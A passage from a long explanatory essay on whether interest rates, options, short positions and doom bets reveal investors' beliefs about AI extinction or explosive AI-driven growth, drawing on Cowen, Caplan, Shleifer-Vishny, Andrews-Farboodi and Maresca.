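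Cowen doesn't accept such purchases as proof of belief. He argues that someone who buys shares can be completely wrong about AI and still earn the normal return for the risk, whereas a short position is costly to anyone who doesn't mean it. This is a fair point about an index fund and, to a lesser degree, about Nvidia, but it fails for the call options, which expire worthless unless the market soars. Strange Loop Canon makes the better objection that these trades are bets on AI becoming powerful, not on it being deadly. People who bought Nvidia early deserve credit for foreseeing how far AI would come, but their profits are little evidence of whether it will kill anyone. Some people also buy AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs, which doesn't require a forecast of doom.

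*The end times portfolio is long*, an essay from November 2024 that *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reprints in part, tests the matter with a model. It considers four ways to act on a fear of AI: short the market, buy AI shares, spend more now, or stop saving for retirement. The investor in the model can hold a safe bond, AI shares and other shares. With only one kind of share, the standard formula for the fraction of wealth to put into it is

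$$w=\frac{\mu-r}{\gamma\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average return on shares, $r$ is the return on the bond, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the share return (a measure of how widely it varies from year to year) and γ is risk aversion. If shares return 7% on average, the bond returns 2%, $\sigma$ is 20% and γ is 2.5, the investor should hold half their wealth in shares. The chance of extinction does not appear in the formula. Extinction would make the bond as worthless as the shares, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

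A risk of extinction does give investors a reason to spend more. In the standard version of this model, with risk aversion (γ) of 1 and impatience of 1% a year, an investor spends 1% of their wealth each year. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years raises that to about 7.9%. With γ at 5, the same risk raises the spending rate by only about 1.4 percentage points, because a very risk-averse person worries more about running out of money if the world survives.

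The model supports Chivers's view that fear of extinction is not in itself a reason to short shares. But it assumes that the average return on shares and its variability stay the same over time, which rules out the crash before extinction that Cowen has in mind. Someone who expects such a crash should expect lower returns on shares and may want protection. The essay allows for this possibility, then examines whether any plausible set of beliefs would justify a short position.

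### What a put would pay

Suppose, for illustration, that a one-year put on the whole stock market costs 0.5% of the value of the shares it covers, and that its strike, the price at which the holder may sell, is 60% of today's level. Covering $1 million of shares then costs $5,000 a year. If the market falls to 50% of today's level, the holder can sell shares worth $500,000 for $600,000, so the put pays $100,000. If the market falls to 20%, the put pays $400,000.

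The table compares this put with $1 million of shares and with a $100,000 short position. It leaves out dividends and the cost of borrowing shares.

| What happens within the year | $1 million of shares | $100,000 short position | Put bought for $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom: shares double | gains $1,000,000 | loses $100,000 | loses $5,000 |
| Sudden extinction | worthless | worthless | worthless |
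| Slow disaster: shares fall to 20%, markets stay open | loses $800,000 | gains $80,000 | gains $395,000 |
| Disaster in which exchanges close or the other side of the trade cannot pay | owner cannot sell | gains on paper only | may pay late, in part or never |

The put does well in only one of these futures. In a sudden extinction it is worthless, though Cowen points out that a buyer who paid for it out of savings would not have lived any worse before dying. In the last row, the holder survives and was right, but the firms that sold the puts may have failed. Strange Loop Canon suggests that someone with a few million dollars could ask a bank to design a product that pays out if AI causes a collapse. Such a product would be expensive, and the bank would have to survive the collapse to pay out.

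The put is worth buying if the yearly chance of disaster is higher than the put's cost divided by its payout. If the only disaster is a fall to 50%, the break-even chance is 5% a year, because 5% of the $100,000 payout equals the $5,000 cost. If the disaster is a fall to 20%, the break-even chance is 1.25% a year. Over ten years, these yearly chances compound to about 40% and 12%.

The force of Cowen's challenge therefore depends on how worried a person is. A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within a decade, just below Evan Hubinger's estimate, works out to about 1.05% a year. At that level of risk, the put would pay back slightly less than it cost on average, even if every catastrophe began with the market falling to 20% of its previous level and left time to collect. A 50% chance within a decade works out to about 6.7% a year, and the put then breaks even if only about one catastrophe in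 five happens that way. Someone that worried who also expects some warning has a good reason to buy the put.

These thresholds are too strict in one way, because puts also pay out in crashes unrelated to AI. If ordinary crashes account for an average payout of $2,500 a year, payouts from AI-driven crashes have to cover only the other $2,500, and the break-even chance of a fall to 20% drops to about 0.6% a year. A dollar is also worth more to someone who has just lost most of their savings, so a cautious person might buy puts even if the chance were lower than that.

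Timing is a bigger problem. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on effective altruism, was among those who said they wouldn't know which shares to short or when. Cowen answered that the danger can't be very systemic if it matters much which shares one picks, and that nobody needs a ten-year option because they can keep buying shorter ones. A put on the whole market removes the need to pick shares. Buying a new one each year also keeps the strike near the current price, whereas a put bought at the start may pay nothing if the market triples before it crashes.

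But the yearly puts pay only if the market falls fast. Suppose it falls by 30% a year for three years, from 100 to 70, then 49, then about 34. The first put has a strike of 60, the second 42 and the third about 29, so all three expire worthless although shares have lost two thirds of their value. The holder could still profit by selling a put during a mid-year panic, when other people will pay more for protection. Short sellers don't have this problem, but a boom before the crash may ruin them.

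### Bets that pay the pessimist first

People who disagree about the future can also bet with each other directly. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that inflation-adjusted US output per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Either side can expect to be alive to collect if it wins. Ignoring interest, the bet favours MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth is above 20%.

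The pessimist can't collect after winning a bet on extinction. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes the solution: "The optimist prepays the pessimist." Bryan Caplan, an economist, first made such a bet in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Caplan paid $100 upfront. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that doesn't share human goals has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017), the world has not ended if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth. Caplan also wins if a person deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

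Caplan described this as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. At that rate, $100 doubles in thirteen years without any bet. The same arithmetic shows how little the bet reveals about Yudkowsky's beliefs. If $q$ is the chance that the world ends in time and $r$ is the real interest rate at which he could otherwise borrow or invest, he gains on average when

$$q>1-\frac{(1+r)^{13}}{2}$$

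If $r$ is zero, he gains from the bet only if the chance of doom is above 50%. If $r$ is 2%, the chance must be above about 35%, and if $r$ is 5.5%, he gains at almost any chance above zero. In any case, $100 is too little for most people to plan their finances around.

Such a bet is in effect a loan without collateral. The optimist hands over money and has to trust the pessimist to repay it years later. If the pessimist spends the money, they may be unable to repay it. To guarantee repayment, they would have to lock up $200 after receiving only $100, which would leave them with $100 less to spend before the predicted end of the world.

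*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) shows how much such a bet depends on trust. Greg Colbourn thought that AI matching human abilities was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo €20,000 plus inflation. Grilo could have earned about 20% over the period by investing in shares, so he calculated that he needed to receive at least 60% of the promised sum on average. He expected to receive 90%. He put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year, so almost all of the expected 10% shortfall came from the ordinary risk that a borrower doesn't pay.

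Commenters on Grilo's post pointed out that Colbourn could have done better with a bank loan, which he also wouldn't have to repay after extinction. The bet costs him about 21% a year on top of inflation. Colbourn replied that he couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income, and that loans secured on his cryptocurrency cost around 10% and might become more expensive. One person was willing to make a similar bet if a building secured the debt, but another had heard secondhand that a lawyer thought a court wouldn't enforce such a contract. Colbourn said his main motive was to show that he was serious. His willingness to accept poor terms suggests that he was, but it also means that one can't calculate his probability of doom from the odds.

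In 2026 Colbourn made another bet, this time with Caplan, who paid him $250 in return for $500 plus inflation if the world still exists at the start of 2030. Caplan added that he had never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, which he thinks they would obviously do if they took their view seriously. But by the same arithmetic as for bonds, a 10% chance of extinction within ten years lowers the expected cost of borrowing by only about one percentage point of interest a year, which is little reason to take on heavy debts. Caplan's argument is stronger against someone with good credit who puts the chance at 50% and still doesn't borrow.

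## The argument that no trader is paid to price a catastrophe

Cowen directs his challenge at people with a few thousand dollars to spare, but only professional investors with billions can move the price of government bonds. Critics of the interest-rate argument doubt that anyone pays those investors to think about the end of the world. They think prices contain information only about questions where being right earns money.

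Suppose an analyst at an investment firm works out that a chipmaker's orders are falling. Her knowledge corrects the share price only because the firm pays her to study such things, has enough money for its trades to affect the price, can wait for the next quarterly results, and can spend the profit it makes when the shares fall. The critics think each of these conditions can fail when the question is whether AI will kill everyone.

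### Who studies the question

Most traders manage money for pension funds or rich people. A commenter on an appendix to Chow and colleagues' essay argued that such traders have good reason to work out which shares will outperform, but no reason to tell clients that the world may end and that they should spend their money now. If the end were obvious, some advisers would say so, but nobody would pay an analyst to find out whether the chance was 1% or 10%.

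The commenter, who admitted to knowing little about the subject, may have underestimated how much that answer could be worth. By the earlier formula, if all investors raised their estimate of extinction within ten years from 1% to 10%, the price of a ten-year bond would fall by about 9%. A trader who saw this coming could make a fortune. To know whether traders look for such an opportunity, we would need evidence about how they spend their time.

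Peck's interviews with investors and analysts in September 2026 suggest that investors don't consider the risk of an AI catastrophe. Asked whether investors care about an AI apocalypse, Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said no: "They're not looking at, you know, does this company end civilization?" Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said investors were focused on how much revenue the AI companies could earn. The warnings might even help these companies, because businesses and governments that fear powerful AI will have to buy AI to defend themselves. Singh added that a company wants this kind of attention when it is about to sell shares to the public.

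Other investors worried about the warnings for a different reason. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said some people feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute other shareholders. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, thought it telling that Anthropic's own founder had put a number on the danger, but as an investor he was far less worried about the end of humanity than about operational and security failures.

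None of these people described weighing the danger and finding it small. If investors ignore extinction because thinking about it doesn't help them invest, they would be equally calm whether the risk was 0.1% or 20%, so their calm isn't evidence for either figure. But Peck's article quotes only four people, and they were talking about AI companies rather than government bonds.

Defenders of the interest-rate argument also reply that a few informed people can move a price even if most traders disagree with them, as in Hayek's tin example, because the informed have the most to gain from trading. Whether that holds for extinction depends on whether they could gain anything by trading on it.

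### What a believer can do with the knowledge

Imagine a contract that will pay $100 on an unknown date, plus enough interest to make up for the wait. Patient investors would pay nearly $100 for it today. Now suppose it pays the day after transformative AI arrives, when everyone will be either dead or so rich that money hardly matters. Its owner would then get nothing of value from it. So nobody should want to buy it the day before, or on any earlier day, unless they expect to resell it to a more foolish buyer.

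Critics of the 2023 essay conclude that investors who expect such an end cannot get rich by betting on it and can only save less and spend more. This pushes interest rates up, but one person's spending has no visible effect on the world's supply of savings.

Even a large group of worried investors would have little effect on interest rates. Suppose that investors who own 1% of the world's wealth see a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, and that everyone else sees none. In the savings model from the discussion of Cowen's challenge, with γ at 1, the worried investors would spend about 7.9% of their wealth each year instead of 1%. If the world's wealth is $500 trillion, they own $5 trillion, and their spending rises by about $350 billion a year, roughly 1% of what the world saves in a year. The wealth-weighted average of all investors' estimates is a 0.5% chance of extinction, which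 adds only 5 basis points to the ten-year interest rate, too little for anyone to detect.

Their influence would also shrink. If they earn the same returns as everyone else but spend that much faster, their share of the world's wealth falls from 1% to about 0.5% in ten years. Traders who forecast company profits well usually grow richer, so their views count for more over time, but people who forecast extinction well can only grow poorer or die. As long as markets exist, their track record will look bad even if their estimate of the risk was accurate.

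### Selling bonds before the end

Unlike the contract in the example, which pays only after the catastrophe, a short position in long-term bonds pays as soon as yields rise, which could happen many years earlier. At a real yield of 2.75%, the American rate in March 2026, a bond that makes a single payment of $1 in thirty years costs about 44 cents. If the yield rises to 3.75%, the price drops to 33 cents. Someone who had sold $100 million of these bonds short would gain about $25 million and could spend it right away.

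This trade would have made a profit. The 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, just before the essay appeared, and by March 2026 the price of such a bond had fallen by about a fifth after inflation. Since Halperin attributes most of the rise in rates to monetary policy, the profit would not have shown that the seller was right about AI.

Chow and colleagues also argue that investors have unusually strong reasons to get real interest rates right. Real rates affect the value of every asset, so if they are wrong, every asset is mispriced and investors who notice can make a lot of money. A pension fund that has promised payments for the next forty years needs to forecast growth and interest rates whatever it thinks of AI. Growth of 30% a year would upend its plans, so it has a strong reason to ask whether such growth is coming.

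The critics reply that shorting bonds is a bet on other people's opinions, so a trader could be right about AI and still lose money. The trade pays only if many savers come to expect transformative AI, early enough for the trader to enjoy the profit, and respond by saving less. They might instead save more because they fear losing their jobs to AI.

Waiting also costs money. Suppose keeping the short position open costs 1% of its value a year, because the bonds yield more than the trader earns on cash. The trade then breaks even if there is about a 4% chance each year that yields jump by one percentage point. Someone who expects public opinion to shift within a decade has a good reason to make this trade, but someone who expects a sudden end without warning doesn't, for the same reason that Cowen's puts are of little use to them.

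The defenders therefore have the better case on growth, and the critics have the better case on sudden extinction. Many institutions would profit from foreseeing explosive growth, so the argument still holds for growth if they take the possibility seriously. Critics said in 2023 that traders had not considered the probability of transformative AI at all. That is harder to believe now that the financial press has reported on an investor letter forecasting "full-on superintelligence in 2028" (Dina, November 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). But the objection that no trader is paid to price a catastrophe removes most of the little evidence that low interest rates gave against extinction without a boom or a warning first.

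### Trading with other people's money

Even a trader who is certain to be right in the end may not be able to keep the position open until then. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives the example of two contracts to deliver the same German government bonds. One costs 240,000 marks in London and the other 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and leaves a deposit of 6,500 marks with the exchanges. If both prices move to 242,500, the trader makes 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the trader has to pay in another 5,000 marks. Without that money, the trader must close the position at a loss, even though the two prices are bound to meet.

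Professionals often can't raise the extra money, because they invest for clients who don't understand the strategy. When a correct bet loses at first, the clients can't tell bad luck from bad judgment, so it is reasonable for them to withdraw their money, even though the bet has become more attractive.

Shleifer and Vishny show the effect on prices with a small model. Their numerical example is scaled up here to an asset worth $100 million. Specialised funds know what the asset is worth, and the other buyers will find out later. At first, the other buyers are pessimistic and spend $70 million on it, while the funds spend all the $20 million they have, so the asset sells for $90 million. Then the other buyers become more pessimistic and spend only $60 million. The funds lose about $3 million on their holdings, and their clients withdraw another $0.6 million.

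| | At first | After pessimism deepens | The same, if the funds could replace their losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimists spend | $70.0 million | $60.0 million | $60.0 million |
| Funds spend | $20.0 million | $16.4 million | $20.0 million |
| Price of the asset | $90.0 million | $76.4 million | $80.0 million |
| Return from holding it to the end | 11% | 31% | 25% |

The pessimists cut their spending by $10 million, but the price falls by $13.6 million. The funds sell part of their holding just when the return on it has nearly tripled. If the funds think such a fall is likely enough (above 35% in this example), they hold back some of their money at the start, which also leaves the first price further from the true value.

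Lenders can do as much damage as clients, or more, because they usually demand repayment as soon as a loan's collateral loses too much value. New funds are in the most danger because they have little past success to reassure clients after a loss. Shleifer and Vishny acknowledge that some funds stop clients from withdrawing for one to three years, and that outsiders with fresh money might enter the market. They doubt that outsiders would help much in a crisis, because few know a specialised market well enough.

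A bet on an AI catastrophe would be especially hard to sustain because it might take a decade to pay, and the trader's clients would have to judge an argument on which full-time researchers disagree. Shleifer and Vishny observe that professional arbitrage is concentrated in markets where traders can work out values with some confidence and profit quickly, citing the bond market as an example. This does not clearly support the interest-rate argument, because bond traders are good at comparing one bond with another, and no bond is available that shows what real rates would be if investors understood AI. Their model explains how a wrong price can last, but anyone who thinks today's rates are wrong still needs a separate reason for thinking so.

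### How much money believers have

By 2026, one investor who expected transformative AI had become rich enough to test part of this argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started the hedge fund Situational Awareness in 2024, after publishing an essay of the same name about the coming of superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. The fund bought shares in companies that supply data centres and shorted software companies. Hedgeweek reported that it gained roughly 439% in the first half of 2026.

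The fund had also borrowed heavily. Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, gives its reported leverage as up to 400%. If that means its positions were worth four times its own money, a 25% fall in their value would have wiped it out. In July, AI shares fell sharply while software shares rose, and the banks demanded cash. Citadel, a much larger investment firm, bought the part of the fund's share portfolio that was financed with borrowed money, according to *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026). Son reports that Citadel bought at a discount and that the fund's assets dropped from a peak of $45 billion to around $10 billion. Zuckerman and colleagues put the earlier total at "well over $20 billion", so Son's $45 billion may include borrowed money.

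The fund was young, and its lenders forced it to sell after prices fell, much as Shleifer and Vishny would predict. Shares in its portfolio rose after news of the sale came out, and Citadel's main fund gained 5.9% that month, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book*. Both facts suggest that forced selling had pushed prices too low. An outsider stepped in, but too late to save the fund from a huge loss. It is less clear that Aschenbrenner's bet was correct to begin with, since AI shares fell again in October.

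The fund gained 88.5% over the nine months to September, despite losing 65% in the third quarter. Aschenbrenner told investors that many of his predictions had come true, but that he had learned "how merciless the market is" when he was wrong. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) quotes his new rule: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." By "existential risk" he meant risk to the fund. A more cautious fund is more likely to survive, but it puts less pressure on prices it thinks are wrong.

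Ten billion dollars is about 0.002% of $500 trillion. The worried investors in the earlier example owned 500 times as much and moved the interest rate by only 5 basis points. If the fund kept growing by 88.5% a year, it would need almost ten years to reach $5 trillion, but Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence in two. The July crisis shows a similar difference in scale. BigGo Finance reports that an index of the momentum trade, which buys recent winners and sells recent losers, fell by 17.4% in four trading days, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, stayed near its record.

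Believers don't seem to set the price of AI companies either. Aschenbrenner expects the leading AI companies to be earning revenue at a rate of more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and complains that their current valuations imply only modest growth. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. It sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and a week later they traded as low as $73.85. When believers bid up the shares of a company like this, investors who think the new price is too high can sell to them. Defenders of market efficiency point out that a price can move with little trading if other people infer that the buyer knows something. But Aschenbrenner has published his reasons, so investors who have read them and disagree can learn little from his purchases.

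Investors who believe AI is about to transform the economy also have little reason to short government bonds, the trade on which the interest-rate argument depends. If they are right, the right AI shares should earn them far more. News reports describe the fund Situational Awareness as having positions in shares and private companies, with Anthropic its largest private holding. The fund's closest thing to a bet on harm was its short position in software companies such as Adobe, whose business it expected AI to take.

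## The argument that the same price fits opposite futures

Even if traders study the dangers of AI carefully and have enough money to move prices as far as their beliefs warrant, an outsider may be unable to infer those beliefs from prices. Very different beliefs can produce the same interest rate, and the rate, like the price of tin in Hayek's example, doesn't show what caused it.

### Doom and bliss

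Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, consider two extreme outcomes, "doom" (human extinction) and "bliss" (growth so fast that nobody lacks anything money can buy). In their model, the two affect every asset price in exactly the same way.

People in the model benefit from what they own until some unknown date $T$. After that, their wealth makes no difference to them, because they are either dead or able to have whatever they want. For a bond that pays $1 in $h$ years, the pricing rule becomes

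$$p=P(T\ge h)\times E\left[\beta^{h}\,\frac{u'(c_h)}{u'(c_0)}\;\middle|\;T\ge h\right]$$

The first factor is the chance that neither extreme comes before the bond pays. The second is what a future dollar is worth today, on average, if neither does. The formula has no term for which extreme arrives at $T$. If all investors saw a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, they would pay a tenth less for a ten-year bond than if they expected neither extreme. The discount would be the same if they saw a 10% chance of limitless abundance in that time and no danger of extinction. Either belief adds about one percentage point to the yield.

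Other assets don't help distinguish the two beliefs, because both lower the price of any claim to money on that date by a tenth. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that, under their model, there is "no hope of telling the two apart" from asset prices. Chow and colleagues chose interest rates because both beliefs move them in the same direction, which makes rates a reasonable signal of transformative AI in general but a poor signal of harm.

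The equivalence is exact only if an extra dollar loses all its value. In the earlier example of twenty years of 30% growth, it kept a 190th of its value. A share that paid $190 in that future would be worth as much today as one that paid $1 in a future where nobody had grown richer. Shares and bonds could therefore move differently if investors expected great wealth, whereas extinction would make both worthless. The equivalence also fails if the people who own the most when AI arrives end up controlling it, because wealth would still matter and investors would strongly want assets that pay off in a future of abundance.

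### Two assets that pay on the same day

Prices can sometimes show that something besides the chance of doom or bliss has changed. The test in Andrews and Farboodi's 2026 paper compares two assets that pay on the same date. A change in the chance of either extreme multiplies both prices by the same factor, so it does not change their ratio.

Two hypothetical notes pay out next year. The steady note pays $100 in any economy, and the growth note pays $150 after a boom but $50 after a slump. In the earlier example, $1 to be paid in a boom cost 38.4 cents and $1 to be paid in a slump cost 60 cents. At those prices, the steady note costs $98.40 and the growth note costs $87.60.

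| What investors believe | Steady note | Growth note | Ratio of the prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom and slump equally likely | $98.40 | $87.60 | 0.89 |
| 10% chance of extinction, the rest split equally | $88.56 | $78.84 | 0.89 |
| 10% chance of limitless abundance, the rest split equally | $88.56 | $78.84 | 0.89 |
| 60% chance of a boom, 40% of a slump | $94.08 | $93.12 | 0.99 |

The ratio stays at 0.89 whether investors fear extinction or hope for abundance. A better economic outlook raises it to 0.99, because the growth note pays more in a boom.

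Andrews and Farboodi apply the test to ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS that mature on the same date. With yields of 4.2% and 1.7%, the ratio of the two ten-year prices is

$$\left(\frac{1.042}{1.017}\right)^{-10}\approx 0.78$$

A 1% yearly hazard of extinction would raise the yields to about 5.3% and 2.7%, and the ratio would still be 0.78. Higher expected inflation would lower the ratio because it would raise only the Treasury yield. Around the release of new AI models, the ratio rose for bonds of about nine years or longer. Andrews and Farboodi therefore reject the idea that investors had changed their minds only about how likely the extremes were.

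The word "only" matters, because the test depends on investors keeping the same view of what happens if neither extreme comes. Suppose they decide instead that extinction would come in futures that would otherwise have been booms, so that the chances become 40% boom, 50% slump and 10% extinction. The steady note then costs $90.72 and the growth note $76.08, so fear of extinction has lowered the ratio to 0.84. Andrews and Farboodi note that more effective AI might well go with an earlier $T$. However the ratio moves, it can't show whether investors have doom or bliss in mind.

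### Disasters that leave bondholders alive

Most forecasts of harm from AI are less extreme than extinction, and fear of a disaster that people survive tends to lower interest rates. The interest-rate formula needs two more terms to allow for this:

$$r\approx\rho+\gamma g-\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^{2}\sigma^{2}+\delta-p\left[(1-b)^{-\gamma}-1\right]$$

The first new term covers ordinary uncertainty, where σ is the standard deviation of next year's logarithmic growth. Uncertainty lowers the rate because a bad year raises the value of an extra dollar by more than an equally good year lowers it. With γ at 2, a σ of two percentage points lowers the rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but a σ of ten points lowers it by two percentage points.

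In the second new term, $p$ is the yearly hazard of a survivable disaster rather than a price, and $b$ is the share of consumption that people lose in it. The economists Thomas Rietz, Robert Barro and Xavier Gabaix modeled such rare disasters. If consumption falls by 40%, so that $b$ is 0.4, and γ is 2, an extra dollar becomes worth $0.6^{-2}$, or 2.78 times as much as before, an increase of 1.78. If the hazard is 0.5% a year, the average value of a future dollar rises by 0.5% of 1.78, or 0.89%. People pay that much more for a one-year bond that still pays in the disaster, and the interest rate drops by about 0.89 percentage points.

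A 0.5% yearly risk of extinction raises the rate by 0.5 points. An investor who feared both risks would therefore accept a rate about 0.39 points lower than one who feared neither. To someone watching the bond market, the lower rate would suggest that the investor was calm or expected slower growth.

The two fears can also cancel out. If all investors believed that the hazard of the disaster was 0.5% a year and the hazard of extinction was 0.89% a year, the interest rate in this example would be the same as if AI posed no danger. Over thirty years, that extinction hazard adds up to a 23% chance that everyone dies.

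The next table uses the same γ and the same 40% loss. Each change in beliefs raises the real rate by one percentage point.

| Change in what investors believe | Good or bad news |
|---|---|
| Growth will be half a point faster every year | Good |
| Limitless abundance is one point likelier each year | Good |
| Extinction is one point likelier each year | Bad |
| A survivable disaster is 0.56 points less likely each year | Good |

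The reverse of each change lowers the rate by a point.

The size of the disaster term depends heavily on γ and $b$, neither of which anyone knows well. With γ at 1, the 0.5% hazard of a 40% loss lowers the rate by only 0.33 points, which is smaller than the increase from the same hazard of extinction. With γ at 2 and a loss of 60%, the same hazard lowers the rate by 2.6 points. Larger losses lower the rate further as long as some people survive, but extinction raises it.

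All of this assumes that the bond still pays. Andrews and Farboodi make the same assumption when they distinguish rare disasters from extinction. A government whose economy has just shrunk by 40% might default, or repay in money that inflation has made nearly worthless. In the example, a dollar is worth 2.78 times as much after the disaster, so bondholders who expected to recover less than 36 cents on the dollar would want a higher interest rate. Fear of an AI disaster that also ruined the government's finances could therefore raise or lower rates.

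Comparing yields on bonds of different lengths can partly separate these explanations. If investors are unsure what permanent growth rate AI will bring, their uncertainty compounds with each extra year. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, the uncertainty term becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^{2}h\sigma^{2}$ for a bond of $h$ years if AI's effect on growth starts at once. With γ at 2 and σ at one percentage point, this term lowers a one-year yield by 0.02 points and a thirty-year yield by 0.6 points. A constant hazard of extinction or disaster, or a steady change in growth, moves both yields by the same amount. The comparison can therefore separate this kind of uncertainty from the other causes, but it can't separate those causes from one another.

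### A race to own capital

The argument so far has assumed that everyone shares equally in whatever AI brings. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has written two papers that allow for unequal shares, and they reach opposite conclusions about interest rates.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, supposes that AI will one day replace all human workers. The total amount of labour stays the same, but the wages now go to whoever controls the AI. A household's share of this AI labour depends on how much capital it owned when the AI arrived:

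$$\text{share}_i\propto\left(\frac{k_i}{K}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Here $k_i$ is the household's capital and $K$ is the average. If λ is zero, everyone gets an equal share, and the model reduces to the one that Chow and colleagues use, without extinction. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour. Higher values favour the rich more. The model doesn't specify whether markets or politics determine how AI labour is divided.

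Capital therefore gives its owner an ordinary return and a better position when AI arrives. Suppose a machine earns 3% a year, and the claim on AI labour that comes with it is worth another 7%. Its owner won't sell it to make a loan at 3%, and other people would borrow at 8% to buy one. In the model, interest rates have to rise until lending is as attractive as owning capital.

Maresca takes AI's arrival dates from either Cotra or Metaculus, a forecasting website whose users expect AI sooner. Maresca assumes that productivity grows by 1.8% a year before AI arrives and 30% a year afterwards, and sets γ to 1. The table shows interest rates in the first year after people start to expect AI, while it is still some way off.

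| How far wealth determines control of AI | One-year rate, Cotra's dates | 30-year rate, Cotra's dates | One-year rate, Metaculus dates | 30-year rate, Metaculus dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (λ = 0) | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| In proportion (λ = 1) | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| Very strongly (λ = 4) | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

The race has its biggest effect on short-term loans, whose rates hardly move if people only expect growth. It also leads households to start by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces, whereas without it they run down their capital for the first five to twelve years because they expect to be rich later. The extra saving lowers the return on machines and buildings, but not the premium for owning them when AI arrives. Nobody gets ahead, because the model's households all start with the same wealth and save the same amount, so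 they would all be better off if they could agree to stop racing.

Maresca calls the saving rates "admittedly extreme" and expects real households to respond less. The model also assumes that only capital, not bonds, counts towards a household's share of AI labour. This assumption is less visible but matters at least as much for interest rates. If bondholders could also use their wealth to gain control of AI, bonds would carry the same premium as capital, and people would no longer need a high interest rate to hold them. By the model's logic, the extra saving might then push rates down.

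### A rush into safe savings

In Maresca's second paper (2026), the rush to save does push rates down. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%. The effect on bond yields is negative and small at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

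AI can do most human work in this model too, but only some households own shares and other risky assets. The rest live on their wages and can save only in safe assets. As AI takes over their work, they "increase their savings in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", in a passage quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. These workers, rather than the people who own the AI, are the main buyers of safe bonds. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the workers' consumption may fall even as total consumption rises.

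In the basic formula, the interest rate each group requires depends on the growth it expects in its own consumption, not on the growth of the whole economy. With ρ at 1% and γ at 2, workers who expect their consumption to shrink by 0.5% a year would lend at 0%, while owners who expect theirs to grow by 15% a year would want 31%.

The owners would want to borrow from the workers at zero interest and buy shares that return over 20%. If they all did so without limit, they would bid up the interest rate until the opportunity disappeared. Such a large gap can last only if something holds them back, such as borrowing limits or the danger of ruin if shares crash. A huge equity premium therefore fits a world in which shares offer very high returns but carry risks that frighten investors. Share prices are just as hard to interpret, since the investors in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) accept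 lower returns on AI shares because these pay off when AI displaces their own consumption.

In both of Maresca's models, the prospect of AI makes people save more, whereas in Chow and colleagues' model it makes them save less. Maresca's two results differ mainly because of what people can do with their savings. In the 2025 model, everyone can buy capital, so lenders have to be paid for giving it up. In the 2026 model, many people can only lend, so they compete to lend and the interest rate falls. Maresca also assumes slower growth in the second paper, 11% rather than 30%, but even 11% growth would raise interest rates if everyone shared in it.

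Maresca doesn't withdraw the earlier forecast. According to the second paper, as quoted by Blockworks, the two "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". That range runs from about zero to 16%, which includes the US 30-year real rate of 2.75% in March 2026.

Chow and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a rise in real rates was "a basic implication of all modern asset pricing models". Maresca's second model is a counterexample, at least for the growth half of their argument. The model also matters for forecasts of harm, because one harm people worry about is workers losing their livelihoods to AI. If workers respond by saving whatever they can, we would expect low interest rates before that harm, so low rates can't be evidence against it.

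### Growth that makes a dollar worth more

Another objection applies even if everyone gains equally. The formula assumes that people who consume more have less use for an extra dollar, but a richer world also has new things to buy. Nicholas Decker makes this point in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). Televisions, for example, have become much better as well as cheaper. If goods kept the same price but improved greatly, a dollar would buy more enjoyment in the future than it does now, so people would want to save more. The approach of powerful AI could then raise saving and lower interest rates.

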